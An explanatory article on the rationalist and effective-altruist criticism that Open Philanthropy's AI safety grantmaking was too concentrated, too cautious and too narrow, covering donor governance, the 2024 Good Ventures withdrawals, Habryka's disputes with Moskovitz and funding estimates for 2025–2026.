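# The rationalist criticism that Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding was too cautious and too narrow

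## The funder, its donors and its critics

Open Philanthropy (Open Phil) is an American grantmaking organization that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It funds global health, scientific research, farm animal welfare and several other causes, and since 2015 it has paid for work on the risks of advanced AI. That work includes technical research on keeping AI systems under human control, studies of how governments and companies should handle these systems, and training for people who want to enter the field. Open Phil has long been the field's largest philanthropic funder.

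Some of the sharpest criticism of Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending comes from people who agree with it about the danger of AI. They write mostly on LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong is a forum about reasoning and AI, and the people and organizations that grew up around it make up the rationalist community. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. The two communities overlap heavily, and many of their members work, or have worked, for organizations that Open Phil supported. The critics argue, roughly, that Open Phil was too cautious and too narrow for a funder with so much influence in a small field.

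### How a grant came about

Open Phil gives away its donors' money. Most of it comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana, and Cari Tuna, who set up the foundation Good Ventures with him. Open Phil began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and according to GiveWell (2017) it became an independent organization in June 2017.

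Open Phil's staff found and evaluated potential grants. In *Our Grantmaking So Far*, Toner described the process as the organization prepared to make more grants in 2016. A program officer, a specialist in one cause, heard of an opportunity and decided whether to pursue it. The officer first looked briefly at how much money was needed, what it was for, who else might fund it and what could go wrong. The officer then needed colleagues' permission to express "strong interest", so that applicants would not spend weeks on a proposal nobody wanted. After the details were worked out, senior staff had to sign off. Open Phil then made a recommendation to whichever body held the money, at that time usually a donor-advised fund, and that body made the final decision.

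On paper, this was a fairly bold design. Toner wrote that a grantee needed neither a strong track record nor a demonstrable evidence base. Under a rule added in a 2017 update, senior staff had to agree with at least half of an officer's grantmaking. For another 40%, it was enough that they could imagine being persuaded if they knew more. The officer could give away the last 10% at discretion, subject to basic checks for risks to Open Phil. The critics object to how this arrangement turned out, though few would object to the rule itself.

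Good Ventures has no full-time staff and does not take unsolicited requests. In 2023 it funded $575 million of grants that Open Phil had recommended and about $4 million of grants in other areas of interest to the foundation. In practice, then, an AI safety group that wanted Good Ventures money had to go through Open Phil. The donors, Tuna and Moskovitz, help govern both organizations. Good Ventures' *Governance* lists Tuna as chair of the foundation's board and Moskovitz as its secretary and treasurer. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, both also sit on the boards that govern Open Phil, which Tuna chairs. The two donors also cover Open Phil's running costs.

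The donors' involvement in grant decisions has varied. Alexander Berger recalled in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) that in the very early days, getting a grant approved meant emailing Tuna. Staff later made many decisions on their own. In March 2024 Berger, by then the chief executive, wrote that the donors had become more involved again, and that some decisions staff would recently have made alone would now reflect the donors' input.

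Critics and defenders tend to misunderstand each other about why a grant failed. A grant can fail because the staff think it is not good enough, or because the staff like it but Good Ventures does not want to pay. A critic who writes that "Open Phil won't fund" some kind of work usually means that the work gets no money, whatever the reason. A member of staff reads this as a criticism of the staff's judgment and answers, perhaps truthfully, that they think well of the work and have mentioned it to other donors, which does not contradict the critic's claim.

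Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, is the clearest case. *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a late 2024 fundraising appeal by its head, Oliver Habryka, said that Good Ventures would no longer accept Open Phil's recommendations to fund Lightcone. As far as Habryka knew, most Open Phil staff working on AI safety still thought LessWrong was well worth funding. If he is right, Lightcone did lose the funding, but "Open Phil rejected Lightcone" misrepresents the staff's opinion.

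Even if the two bodies are judged separately, Open Phil's staff bear some responsibility, because they choose which grants to propose to the donors, and people stop proposing grants they expect to be refused. Habryka made a similar argument in a podcast episode, *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025). He said a project had to carry an obviously low risk to reputation, because Open Phil's employees had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. If he is right, the donors' preferences could shape the whole portfolio without the donors rejecting a single grant. But his is an outsider's account, and it is hard to check because there is no record of grants that nobody proposed.

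*Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) reports that donors other than Good Ventures accounted for about 15% of the money Open Phil raised or directed in 2024, across all causes. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in November 2025 that these outside donors had given more than $300 million over two years, mostly to global health causes, so the 15% figure probably overstates how much outside money was available to most of the AI groups in this dispute.

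### The critics and the other funders

Habryka is the most persistent critic, with the most detailed knowledge and the most at stake. Lightcone runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley. Its three big funders in the preceding years had been Open Phil, the FTX Future Fund (a donor that collapsed in 2022) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In the 2024 appeal, Habryka estimated very roughly that two thirds of that support had gone and that half of the remainder was committed to paying off a legal settlement, which left a sixth. Lightcone's annual spending had fallen from $8 million to $3 million. He asked readers for another $3 million and argued that no organization had done more per dollar against AI risk in the previous five years. Readers should expect someone in that position to call the funder's change of heart a mistake.

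Habryka had also been a grantmaker. For about five years he spent 10 to 20% of his working time on the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations and has a small group of managers choose the grants. This gave him inside experience of the same field and many of the same applicants. It also cost Lightcone money, because Lightcone never applied to the fund in order to avoid a conflict of interest.

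The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Once or twice a year, a changing panel of "recommenders", usually people Tallinn respects, assesses applications. Lightcone helped to build the S-Process, the software and rules that combine the panel's views, and several funders had used it to distribute over $100 million by late 2024. Habryka's best guess is that the S-Process roughly doubled the good that money did, but the appeal gives a joke instead of a calculation to support this. Lightcone then ran its own funding round, Lightspeed Grants, which Habryka thought could grow to move hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He wrote that his funders other than the Survival and Flourishing Fund were less keen on this line of work than on Lightcone's other projects.

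When Habryka says that AI safety needs more and different funders, he is also, increasingly, describing a service his own organisation offers. Lightcone Commons, a platform through which donors can share evaluators and split the cost of grants, had decided its first round by 2026. The notice for an interview, *Oliver Habryka interview good discourse needs leadership*, mentions a "$35m/quarter project to reform grantmaking", presumably the same one. This interest doesn't make his criticism wrong, but it does mean that his statements about what happened to Lightcone deserve more trust than his estimates of what the field lost. He also makes the same complaint about a funder that didn't drop him. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, he calls the Survival and Flourishing Fund risk averse as well, although it was still paying him when others had stopped.

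Eliezer Yudkowsky and Michael Dickens also come up repeatedly. Yudkowsky, whose essays gave LessWrong its start, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organizations working on the danger of AI smarter than people. Dickens is an independent researcher who publishes long comparisons of charities to decide where to give his own money, so he approaches Open Phil as a fellow donor.

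AI safety has since gained more funders. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) lists employees of the leading AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation alongside Tallinn and Moskovitz. Those newer sources provided little funding in the years that most of the argument concerns.

### From the first AI grants to the new name

Open Phil started making AI grants in 2015, when few other philanthropists cared about the subject. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder, led the organization from the time it became independent in 2017, and in 2021 he asked Berger to share the job of chief executive.

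Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, then set up the FTX Future Fund, which quickly became a second major donor to work on AI and pandemics. Open Phil expected it to give away tens of billions of dollars in the long run, but Berger later described that forecast as very wrong. FTX collapsed amid fraud in late 2022, which ended the Future Fund. Some grantees never received money they had planned around, and others had to give money back. Lightcone returned about half of what it had received and spent a further 15% on lawyers.

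Open Phil's available assets also fell by about half during 2022, largely because of the price of Meta shares, and had recovered only half of the loss by March 2024. It paused new commitments to its program on global catastrophic risks, which covers AI and pandemics, and lifted the pause early in 2023. It also raised the standard for grants in that program. This may help explain what critics later said about 2023, because groups that had lost one large funder turned to the other just after it had become more selective. Many applicants would have been disappointed even if nobody at Good Ventures had considered reputation.

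Karnofsky left the post to work on AI risk full time, and in July 2023 Berger became sole chief executive. Berger had previously worked on US policy and then on global health and wellbeing. Some critics later saw the handover as the point where things went wrong.

Habryka dates the change to mid-2023 or early 2024, and in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* he attributes it to Moskovitz becoming more worried about his reputation. Berger's March 2024 review broadly supports the timing but offers little support for the motive. It mentions that Moskovitz had been thinking more about philanthropy and moral uncertainty, but says that Tuna in particular had more appetite to engage, and it gives no reputational reason for the donors' renewed involvement. Both accounts could be true, since Berger, as chief executive, had reasons to be tactful about his organization's funders. Good Ventures withdrew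 from several areas of work in June 2024.

Within about eighteen months, the FTX money was lost, the bar for grants rose, and both the chief executive and the donors' involvement changed. Anyone who blames one of these changes for a particular refusal in late 2023 has to explain why the other three were not responsible, which people posting in the forum threads seldom try to do.

On 18 November 2025, Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), it said that the name better fits a funder and adviser that works with many donors, and that it had always stayed separate from Good Ventures so that it could one day advise others. It also turned its programs into funds that outside donors can join. Tuna and Moskovitz remain on its boards (Coefficient Giving, *Our Structure*).

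### Three charges and a patchy record

Critics make three charges, often in the same comment. The first is that too much of the field depended on a single source of money, or on a single group's judgment. The second is that Open Phil preferred grantees who were easy to defend and passed over odd research, blunt advocacy and the rationalist community's own institutions. The third is that it spent too little, or too late, given how fast AI was moving.

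Any one of these charges could be true of a funder without the others. If a field's only funder is a billionaire who writes cheques to eccentrics within a week, funding is concentrated, but none of the other charges apply. A small foundation that backs only tenured professors is narrow, but this hardly matters if there are ten other foundations. The remedies also differ. Hiring more grantmakers would speed up decisions, but it wouldn't help an applicant whom the donor has ruled out. The problems do make each other worse, since a refusal hurts more when the applicant has no other funder to turn to, and this is probably why people treat them as one.

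Most of the evidence is in forum comments, especially from 2023 and 2024, along with a few long posts and the podcast. Staff and donors sometimes answered in the same threads. For instance, when the researcher Ozzie Gooen wrote that Open Phil had given surprisingly little support to technical AI safety, Favaloro, who makes grants in that area, partly agreed in a comment. The podcast, *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, is more lopsided. Its hosts call it "pretty one sided", and Open Phil declined to record an episode but sent a written response.

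Comments like these mix what the writer knows with what the writer has inferred. Habryka knows whether Good Ventures funds Lightcone. He has heard from Open Phil staff what they think of LessWrong, which is good but secondhand evidence. He is inferring why Moskovitz changed course.

Few posts from 2019 to 2022 make these charges, so the written record only weakly supports the usual dating of the criticism to about 2019. Early in 2023, an EA Forum contributor still found specific criticism of Open Phil so scarce there that they opened a thread to invite some. Open Phil's relations with Lightcone also seem to have been good in the earlier years. In a survey Open Phil ran in 2020, LessWrong ranked second for cost-effectiveness among the five organizations whose figures Habryka reproduces in the 2024 appeal. The S-Process does date from about 2019, so the attempt to build other funding routes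 may be older than the public argument about why they were needed.

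## Whether AI safety depended too much on one funder

"Monoculture" in this dispute can mean a single source of money or a single way of judging grants, and a field can have either without the other. Suppose one donor lets ten assessors with clashing views give away ten million dollars each and never overrules them. An odd project then has ten separate chances, but every group in the field is in trouble if the donor loses interest. Now suppose ten donors each employ an adviser, and the advisers trained together and consult each other before every decision. Any one donor could leave without much harm, but an applicant who fails to convince one adviser will probably fail with the other nine.

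The Survival and Flourishing Fund comes fairly close to having a single donor with many assessors. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, twelve recommenders on three tracks advised one funder, Tallinn, in that year's round. The Long-Term Future Fund used to be closer to the opposite, with many small donors but a chair who, from April 2021, also worked at Open Phil. The chair's supervisor there, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of the charity that housed the fund and regularly met the head of EA Funds, the group that included the fund. Open Phil also supplied a substantial part of the fund's budget, so in practice the fund depended on Open Phil for both money and judgment.

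### Habryka's case against Open Phil

In June 2024, when Good Ventures announced that it was leaving several areas, Habryka wrote on the EA Forum that Open Phil was largely responsible for how centralized funding had become. He argued that Open Phil dominated the field and was free to help other funders get started, but instead declined to pay for his work on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, and discouraged him from doing that work at all.

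Hardly anyone disputes that Open Phil dominated AI safety funding. Berger, announcing the withdrawals, called heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk", especially in work on global catastrophes. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* ranks the Survival and Flourishing Fund second to Open Phil, with about $7 million for AI safety in 2022. In November of that year, Open Phil gave $5.16 million to a single grantee, the Center for AI Safety.

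Open Phil also tried to help another funder become more independent. In 2023, after FTX collapsed, Open Phil staff proposed to EA Funds that the two organizations separate. The chairs of the Long-Term Future Fund and its sister fund for effective altruism projects would step down. Open Phil would replace its fixed grant with a match, paying two dollars for every dollar the public gave, up to $3.5 million per fund over six months. It would not match donations from the largest donors, since Zabel didn't want the funds to become more dependent on the field's existing large donors.

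The plan was sensible but small. The Long-Term Future Fund expected about $120,000 a month from the public, which the match would raise to $360,000, but it thought it could spend $1 million a month well. Donors had used up the fund's whole match by December. Still, a funder that wanted no rivals would not have set up the match, and Habryka's account leaves it out.

Habryka's own projects are harder to judge. Another commenter objected that Tallinn already wanted to give large sums, so it was natural for him to pay for the system that distributed them. If Open Phil had added money for grants, the field would have gained another way to spend Open Phil's money but no new donor. Habryka replied that he had asked only for development and running costs. Lightspeed was meant to be something that funders other than Tallinn could use. That answers the objection about regranting, but Habryka also conceded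 that it was "not a crazy decision" to think Tallinn better placed to pay.

Outsiders could easily have missed Lightspeed's larger purpose. When it opened, one reader asked how it differed from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, since Tallinn was the main funder of both and the visible difference was speed. Habryka told Chen in 2026 that the Lightspeed round had mostly advertised a good experience for applicants, and that he now needed to explain the benefits to donors. If he was right, lack of money from Open Phil was only one of the reasons new donors stayed away.

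He thought the discouragement did more damage than the refusals. By his account it came mostly through casual conversations with Open Phil staff and people around them, which nobody else can check. Moskovitz replied that he was sorry to hear Open Phil "may have" dissuaded Habryka, which accepts the complaint without confirming it. (Moskovitz has since deleted his account, so his comments now appear as anonymous, but the people replying address him by name.)

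Moskovitz conceded much of the larger point. He wrote that he too wanted more donors, and that having Good Ventures as the sole funder made them harder to find. He said he regretted that the field had recently lost time and energy, and he accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for it. He hadn't thought two big donors were enough, but when FTX arrived, it had felt to him as though more would follow.

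The main difficulty for Habryka's conclusion is that Open Phil did not cause the loss of FTX, the second large donor. Few other rich people cared about AI risk in those years. Open Phil is "largely responsible" only if a modest software grant and some encouragement would have brought in donors on a scale that mattered.

A later version of the idea offers a partial test. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) lists tentative pledges for the platform's first round: $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that others matched it, about $5 million from Moskovitz, and at least $5 million from two anonymous donors. Most of the rest was to come from two existing funds. A shared platform can evidently attract donors besides Tallinn. But Tallinn and Moskovitz were to supply about 60% of the money, and a platform launched in 2026 had far more AI philanthropy to draw on than Lightspeed did. Open Phil probably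 passed up a cheap experiment worth trying, but this evidence isn't enough to blame it for most of the concentration.

### An endowment outside the donors' control

One commenter suggested that Good Ventures make a large one-time gift to a new, legally independent grantmaker. The grantmaker could spend the money quickly or over many years, and Good Ventures could say that the purpose of the gift was to decentralize funding decisions.

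Moskovitz had once proposed this himself. His team told him that critics would still hold the donors responsible for whatever the new body funded, and he thought they were right. As an example, he said people in San Francisco resented him because they thought he supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. He hadn't voted for Boudin, and his only link was a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported Boudin. Clarifying this publicly barely helped.

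Habryka agreed that an endowment would not protect anyone's reputation. He wanted one because it would create a funder whose money nobody could take back. He said he had argued for this many times over the years but now thought it was too late. Moskovitz said he might return to the idea in some years if real plurality proved impossible.

The Boudin story explains why a donor might dislike an endowment, but it isn't evidence that an endowment would benefit the field less. The proposal would have addressed both kinds of monoculture, provided the new body hired people from outside Open Phil's circle. Recruiting more donors to Open Phil, which Moskovitz preferred at the time, would diversify the sources of money but leave the same people deciding how to spend it. Moskovitz hoped more donors would also make Open Phil more independent of him. He said his power came from the lack of other funders,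 and offered to leave Open Phil's board. Habryka doubted that more donors would make Open Phil more independent, because staff would still worry about how a new donor's grants reflected on Moskovitz. He thought that if a donor of more than about $200 million appeared, some staff should leave and set up a separate organization.

### Grantees that avoided Open Phil's money

Habryka also claimed that Open Phil's dominance grew when strong grantees turned its money down. His examples were the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on making AI systems safe, and METR, which tests what advanced systems can do. He said both had mostly avoided Open Phil because of conflicts of interest. In ARC's case, the conflict involved its founder, Paul Christiano, and Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI at Open Phil.

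Suppose Open Phil has $100 million and all other funders together have $20 million. Two respected groups need a total of $12 million and could easily get it from Open Phil, but they raise it elsewhere to stay independent. That leaves $8 million for all the groups that Open Phil won't fund. Open Phil's refusals now matter much more, even though its share of the total funding hasn't changed.

It is unclear how much this happened. Habryka wrote that a "really huge fraction" of the other money went to ARC and METR, but gave no amounts. Open Phil gave ARC $1.25 million in November 2022, and Habryka accepted that this showed the conflict could be overcome. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Phil's grantmaking on AI governance and policy, said in late 2024 that Open Phil would fund ARC again if ARC could use the money. Another commenter listed METR among the main technical groups that Open Phil supported.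 But Muehlhauser agreed that some organizations prefer funders without Open Phil's connections to particular grantees and AI companies. The effect is therefore probably real, though nobody has shown that it was large.

### How large was Open Phil?

In the same LessWrong discussion, a commenter questioned whether Open Phil was a big funder of technical AI safety. Its website listed only two people making such grants, and the grants went to a handful of organizations and scattered academics. Habryka replied that Open Phil was by far the biggest funder in the field. He put its technical grants at around $50 million a year and the whole field at about $400 million, and said the other main employers and funders were the big AI companies.

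Berger later gave the same figure, roughly $50 million, for technical research in 2024, which is only an eighth of Habryka's total for the field. But Open Phil also paid for policy work and for training new researchers. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its 2024 commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding together at $168 million, or about two fifths of Habryka's total. His total also seems to include what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which independent groups can't apply for. Open Phil's share of the funding available to those groups must have been a good deal higher.

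The commenter was still right about technical work, and Habryka agreed that people often overlook how limited Open Phil's role there was. He thought that limited role had helped AI companies become dominant in safety research. Early-career researchers outside universities depended on a different funder. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* describes the Long-Term Future Fund as the most obvious, and sometimes the only, place for many of them to apply. Their bottleneck was this much smaller fund, though it had itself relied on Open Phil.

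The argument about how much Open Phil influenced donors other than Good Ventures depended on how influence was defined. Late in 2024, Habryka wrote that Good Ventures accounted for at least 95% of the giving that Open Phil influenced. Muehlhauser said this wasn't true, particularly for his own team. Habryka then offered to bet that the 2024 share would exceed 90% after excluding grants that donors would have made anyway. He left Muehlhauser's team out of the bet, since he knew less about it. Muehlhauser did not take the bet, but pointed to a counterexample, evidently the Lead Exposure Action Fund, a joint effort against lead poisoning that raised $104 million to spend over four years. Habryka gave Open Phil credit for half of the fund's outside money, or about $10 million a year, compared with some $600 million a year from Good Ventures. He said it would take three such projects for the outside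 share to reach 5%.

Taken literally, Berger's 15% from other donors contradicts the 95% claim, since it leaves Good Ventures with 85%. It doesn't settle the bet. Let *c* be the fraction of the outside money that donors would not have given without Open Phil. Good Ventures' adjusted share is then

85 / (85 + 15*c*).

The result depends on *c*, the fraction of the credit that Open Phil deserves. If *c* is 1, the share is 85% and Habryka loses, but if *c* is 0.5, the share is about 92% and he wins. He breaks even at a *c* of about 0.63, and his central guess of 95% would require a *c* of about 0.3. Nobody has published an estimate of *c*.

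Berger's figure also covers money "raised or directed", so it may count the lead-poisoning fund's four years of pledges all at once. Coefficient Giving says that in 2025 it more than doubled the money it directed from other donors, to over $200 million, which implies roughly $100 million or less in 2024. Money for lead poisoning could make up most of the 2024 amount.

### The charge of groupthink

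Another LessWrong commenter, who was mainly interested in policy and more comfortable with political maneuvering than Habryka, accused Open Phil of having an "intellectual monoculture". The commenter wrote that people around it felt pressure to stay in line and to check with others before saying or doing anything, and that they were much more willing to criticize action than inaction.

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, led by Dan Hendrycks, published a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI that many prominent researchers signed. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, began to speak out around the same time. The commenter suspected that if either man had been deep in Open Phil's circle, he would have had to defend his plans in documents of ten pages or more, and the warnings might never have appeared. Yet Hendrycks's organization had accepted that $5.16 million from Open Phil only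 months before the statement. The grant doesn't refute the charge, because the commenter was talking about social ties more than money, but it does show that a group could take a large sum from Open Phil and still do something bold.

Muehlhauser, writing separately on misconceptions about Open Phil, said that its grantees often disagreed with each other and sometimes advocated nearly opposite policies. Open Phil had also funded hundreds of people who rejected major premises of its work, including some who doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk at all. This is good evidence against uniform opinions among grantees, but weaker evidence against the pressure to check in, because people can disagree freely in print and still ask permission before they approach a senator.

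The 2023 separation of EA Funds from Open Phil, which Open Phil's own staff had proposed, gives the critics some support. The head of EA Funds hoped for, among other benefits, a greater willingness to disagree with Open Phil and a fund that felt "less beholden" to it. Evidently people on good terms with Open Phil also thought that its position made others hold back, though this is far from proof that it blocked particular projects.

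### Funding in late 2026

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for applicants and donors, estimates what the main funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | 2026, expected ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
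| Others listed | 29 | 50 |

On these numbers, Coefficient's share falls from about 72% to 56%, while money from other funders grows fivefold, to $780 million. Some grants appear twice, and several of the 2026 figures are rough. The Longview estimate, for a group that mainly advises large donors, doubles its growth in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so a group that campaigns against the company may not see the foundation as an alternative to Coefficient. Without the foundation, Coefficient's share is about 65%.

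Much of Coefficient's own money still comes from the same two people. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post from 2026, expects around $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures that year, with more from dozens of other funders. Coefficient Giving hired a managing director in September 2026 to run its multi-donor funds and advise major philanthropists, so the share from other donors may grow. For now, the field has several large donors instead of one, but it could survive the loss of Good Ventures only with very deep cuts.

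Smaller funders can be unreliable too. Habryka told Chen that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had suddenly stopped making its fast advance grants to advocacy groups, which left about 25 organizations without money they had expected. He guessed the freeze held up $3 million to $10 million.

When the Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026, its head explained that other grantmakers now covered much of the same ground and that the managers had other work they thought more valuable. He did not cite a lack of donors. Some of the grants he had most wanted to make also created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. Even after the fund had left Open Phil's influence, he found himself adjusting what he would consider to suit a cautious host.

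According to the bulletin, the fund granted only about $3 million in 2025, but unknown researchers had been able to apply to it without an introduction. Its managers decided to give about a quarter of the remaining money to a successor and distribute the rest themselves, mainly through Lightcone Commons. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes a full-time team under Lowe Lundin, who had led AI grantmaking at another foundation, so the successor adds some new judgment.

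Nobody on Lightcone Commons can veto another funder's grant, but its early evaluators come from a small community. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a popular newsletter on AI, were recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 and agreed to evaluate grants for the first Lightcone Commons round. Yudkowsky and Habryka joined them. An applicant whom Open Phil's staff found too strange might do well with this group, but an applicant who fails to impress the evaluators at one fund may face some of the same people at the other.

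## Whether it chose grantees too narrowly

A funder may refuse a grant because it doubts the work is good, or because nobody on its staff can tell. It may also like the work but worry that funding it would take too much attention or harm its reputation or political standing, or it may object to the applicant's associations. Every funder turns away work it thinks is poor, and most turn away work they can't assess, so Open Phil's critics have a better case where it liked the work but refused for one of the other two reasons.

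Outsiders usually can't tell which reason applied. Muehlhauser wrote in late 2024 that most guesses he had come across about Open Phil's refusals were wrong. The June 2024 withdrawals are more informative than most refusals because one donor discussed his reasons in public for hours.

### The June 2024 withdrawal

Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It also would not expand into new causes for the time being. It said that it had grown too fast, that every new cause took up its leaders' time and energy, and that it wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt more committed to. The foundation took responsibility for the decision, said it did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, and acknowledged that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities.

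So the donors themselves said they were refusing to fund work for reasons other than its value. The percentages also make the withdrawal look smaller than it was for the groups affected. Five percent of its 2023 giving is about $29 million, nearly ten times Lightcone's annual spending by late 2024.

Neither organization published a list of the areas. Berger gave one example, research on whether digital minds could matter morally, which Open Phil's staff had wanted to explore. A commenter also named wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and gene editing. Habryka reported that Lightcone had lost its funding too. Several readers complained that other donors could hardly fill gaps they didn't know about.

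A commenter in the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* wrote that Good Ventures had recently supported much of the animal research at Rethink Priorities, a think tank. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, promised replacement money to sustain the insect work through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. The commenter speculated that Rethink Priorities had also lost significant money for work on digital sentience.

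### An exit from causes or a blacklist

Habryka objected that the announcement misdescribed the policy. He believed, based on an email he had received and on what he had heard from others, that Good Ventures had adopted a blacklist of "methods, associations or conclusions" rather than just leaving certain fields. Suppose an organization spends 80% of its budget on training AI safety researchers and 20% on studying digital minds. It would lose a fifth of its budget if Good Ventures only stopped funding work on digital minds, but all of it under a blacklist, however good the training was.

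Moskovitz conceded much of this. He said that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed" to get rid of the areas causing problems. He had first tried to be more selective, but he couldn't predict a project's results well enough from his impressions when he approved it. He couldn't know every grantee, and he had disagreed with the results too often to rely on Open Phil's judgment. He no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationalist community, "even if it seems to have positive EV", meaning even if he expected it to do more good than harm.

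He did object to what he took as an accusation of lying. Habryka answered that he wouldn't call the announcement a lie, but it should have made the blacklist clearer. Support for the rationalist community can reasonably count as a sub-cause, which would make the announcement accurate. Still, a group that worked on both AI safety and something on the unpublished list could not have learned from the announcement that all its funding was at risk.

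The evidence is strong for Lightcone and weaker for other groups. Habryka later wrote that the policy also affected SPARC and ESPR, which run summer programs for talented students, and several groups in the Czech Republic. According to him, several Open Phil staff confirmed that any work in an excluded area could disqualify a group, with occasional exceptions if that area was a very small part of its work.

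Berger said Open Phil remained open to the excluded areas if another donor would pay. An anonymous commenter who claimed to have sources had heard that managers simply told staff to stop. The commenter suspected that some of Open Phil's leaders also wanted to drop the areas. Habryka pressed Berger to admit that staff could no longer make a "non-trivial chunk" of their most valuable grants and that this was a huge change. Berger accepted "non-trivial" but called "huge" a judgment call.

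### Publicity, energy and responsibility

Habryka suspected that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. He guessed that the donors didn't value the work, and had strong opinions about anything weird or bad for their reputation. Moskovitz replied that he thought all the areas were valuable, at least in expectation. He called the second part of the guess "basically right", but said he was also thinking of costs to effective altruism as a whole. For example, research on digital minds encouraged the idea that AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. He later took back his agreement because readers kept reducing it to a concern about publicity.

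In other comments, he described energy, attention, stress and political influence as "more finite than capital". He was anxious about retribution for his national political work, though he believed in it enough to continue. He had thought about insect welfare for a long time without being convinced, and wanted someone who felt strongly about it to take over. As Open Phil expanded, it added more areas like this, and he went along until it became too much.

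He also felt responsible for what his money did. He said he no longer wanted to see someone he loathed given a platform and then "discover I paid for the platform". He blamed the rationalist habit of decoupling, which means judging a claim separately from its social implications and the person making it. In his view, this had become a kind of purity test that let in people with fringe opinions as long as they held one contrarian view that was true. Habryka thought this poorly described a community that was very selective about whom it respected. Habryka said he had found many people on LessWrong despicable, but his job was to let other users judge for themselves.

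The argument resumed when the podcast came out in 2025. The hosts read Open Phil's written response at the end of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, and some readers defended Moskovitz in the comments. One argued that he felt morally responsible for bad uses of his money, and did not trust Open Phil to prevent them or think the good grants would make up for them. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had mostly confirmed the broad outline and was uncomfortable with its implications. Another reader, who admitted to knowing little of the background, commented on *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, the EA Forum's post of the same episode. This reader thought Moskovitz objected mainly to racism, and accused Habryka of treating a moral disagreement as cowardice about reputation.

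A moral objection can explain the break with Lightcone, which runs an open forum and a conference venue, but not the other exits. Moskovitz said that digital minds did deserve moral concern, and he lacked conviction about insects. Habryka's summary, that a donor became worried about his reputation, is therefore too simple, and Habryka said in the 2024 thread that he had never meant only publicity.

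Leaving these areas might not spare Good Ventures much criticism. One commenter pointed out that most of the recent bad press about effective altruism concerned areas that Good Ventures was keeping, with the possible exception of Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford used for conferences. Moskovitz expected plenty of criticism to continue, but replied that he came from the "less is less" school of public relations.

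Habryka thought there would also be less positive attention. He believed that unusual research had attracted other major donors, including Tallinn and the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb. Moskovitz had the opposite impression, that the movement was becoming less appealing to other funders as it spread into more areas. Neither offered much evidence.

### Habryka's list of the excluded

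In late 2024, Habryka made a much broader claim on LessWrong, writing that Open Phil might no longer want to fund a single organization he had historically been excited about. His examples included MIRI, Lightcone, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Center for Applied Rationality (which teaches reasoning skills) and the Future of Humanity Institute (an Oxford research group on threats to humanity's survival). He also couldn't think of anyone he credited with creating or shaping the field who could still get Open Phil's money. The people he credited included Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute, the economist Robin Hanson and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

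Habryka labeled the comment as speculation, though he was quite confident about the general trend. He listed some exceptions, starting with Christiano and Carl Shulman, another early researcher, who he thought could very likely get funding. Open Phil had also recently funded two organizations he approved of, FAR AI and AI Impacts. He gave even odds that it would reject Buck Shlegeris, who leads the research group Redwood. His list also included Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked at Open Phil.

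The most important qualification was that "unable to get funding" meant unable to get it for the work the person considered most important. The claim is therefore much weaker than it first sounds, because a researcher whom Open Phil would pay to study one problem counts as excluded if they would rather study another. It is also nearly impossible to check without asking each person what they would propose.

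Another commenter, who had been in the field since its early days, called the claim about founders "obviously false" because many of them worked at AI companies or in government and didn't need grants. The examples included Christiano, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind and Jan Leike of Anthropic. Habryka was not much reassured, since he thought the companies' incentives were even worse than Open Phil's. A third participant argued that a funder should try to build up research outside the companies instead of accepting that most of it had moved inside. A researcher without a grant may have taken one of these jobs rather than been rejected by Open Phil, but the jobs don't help a veteran who wants to work independently.

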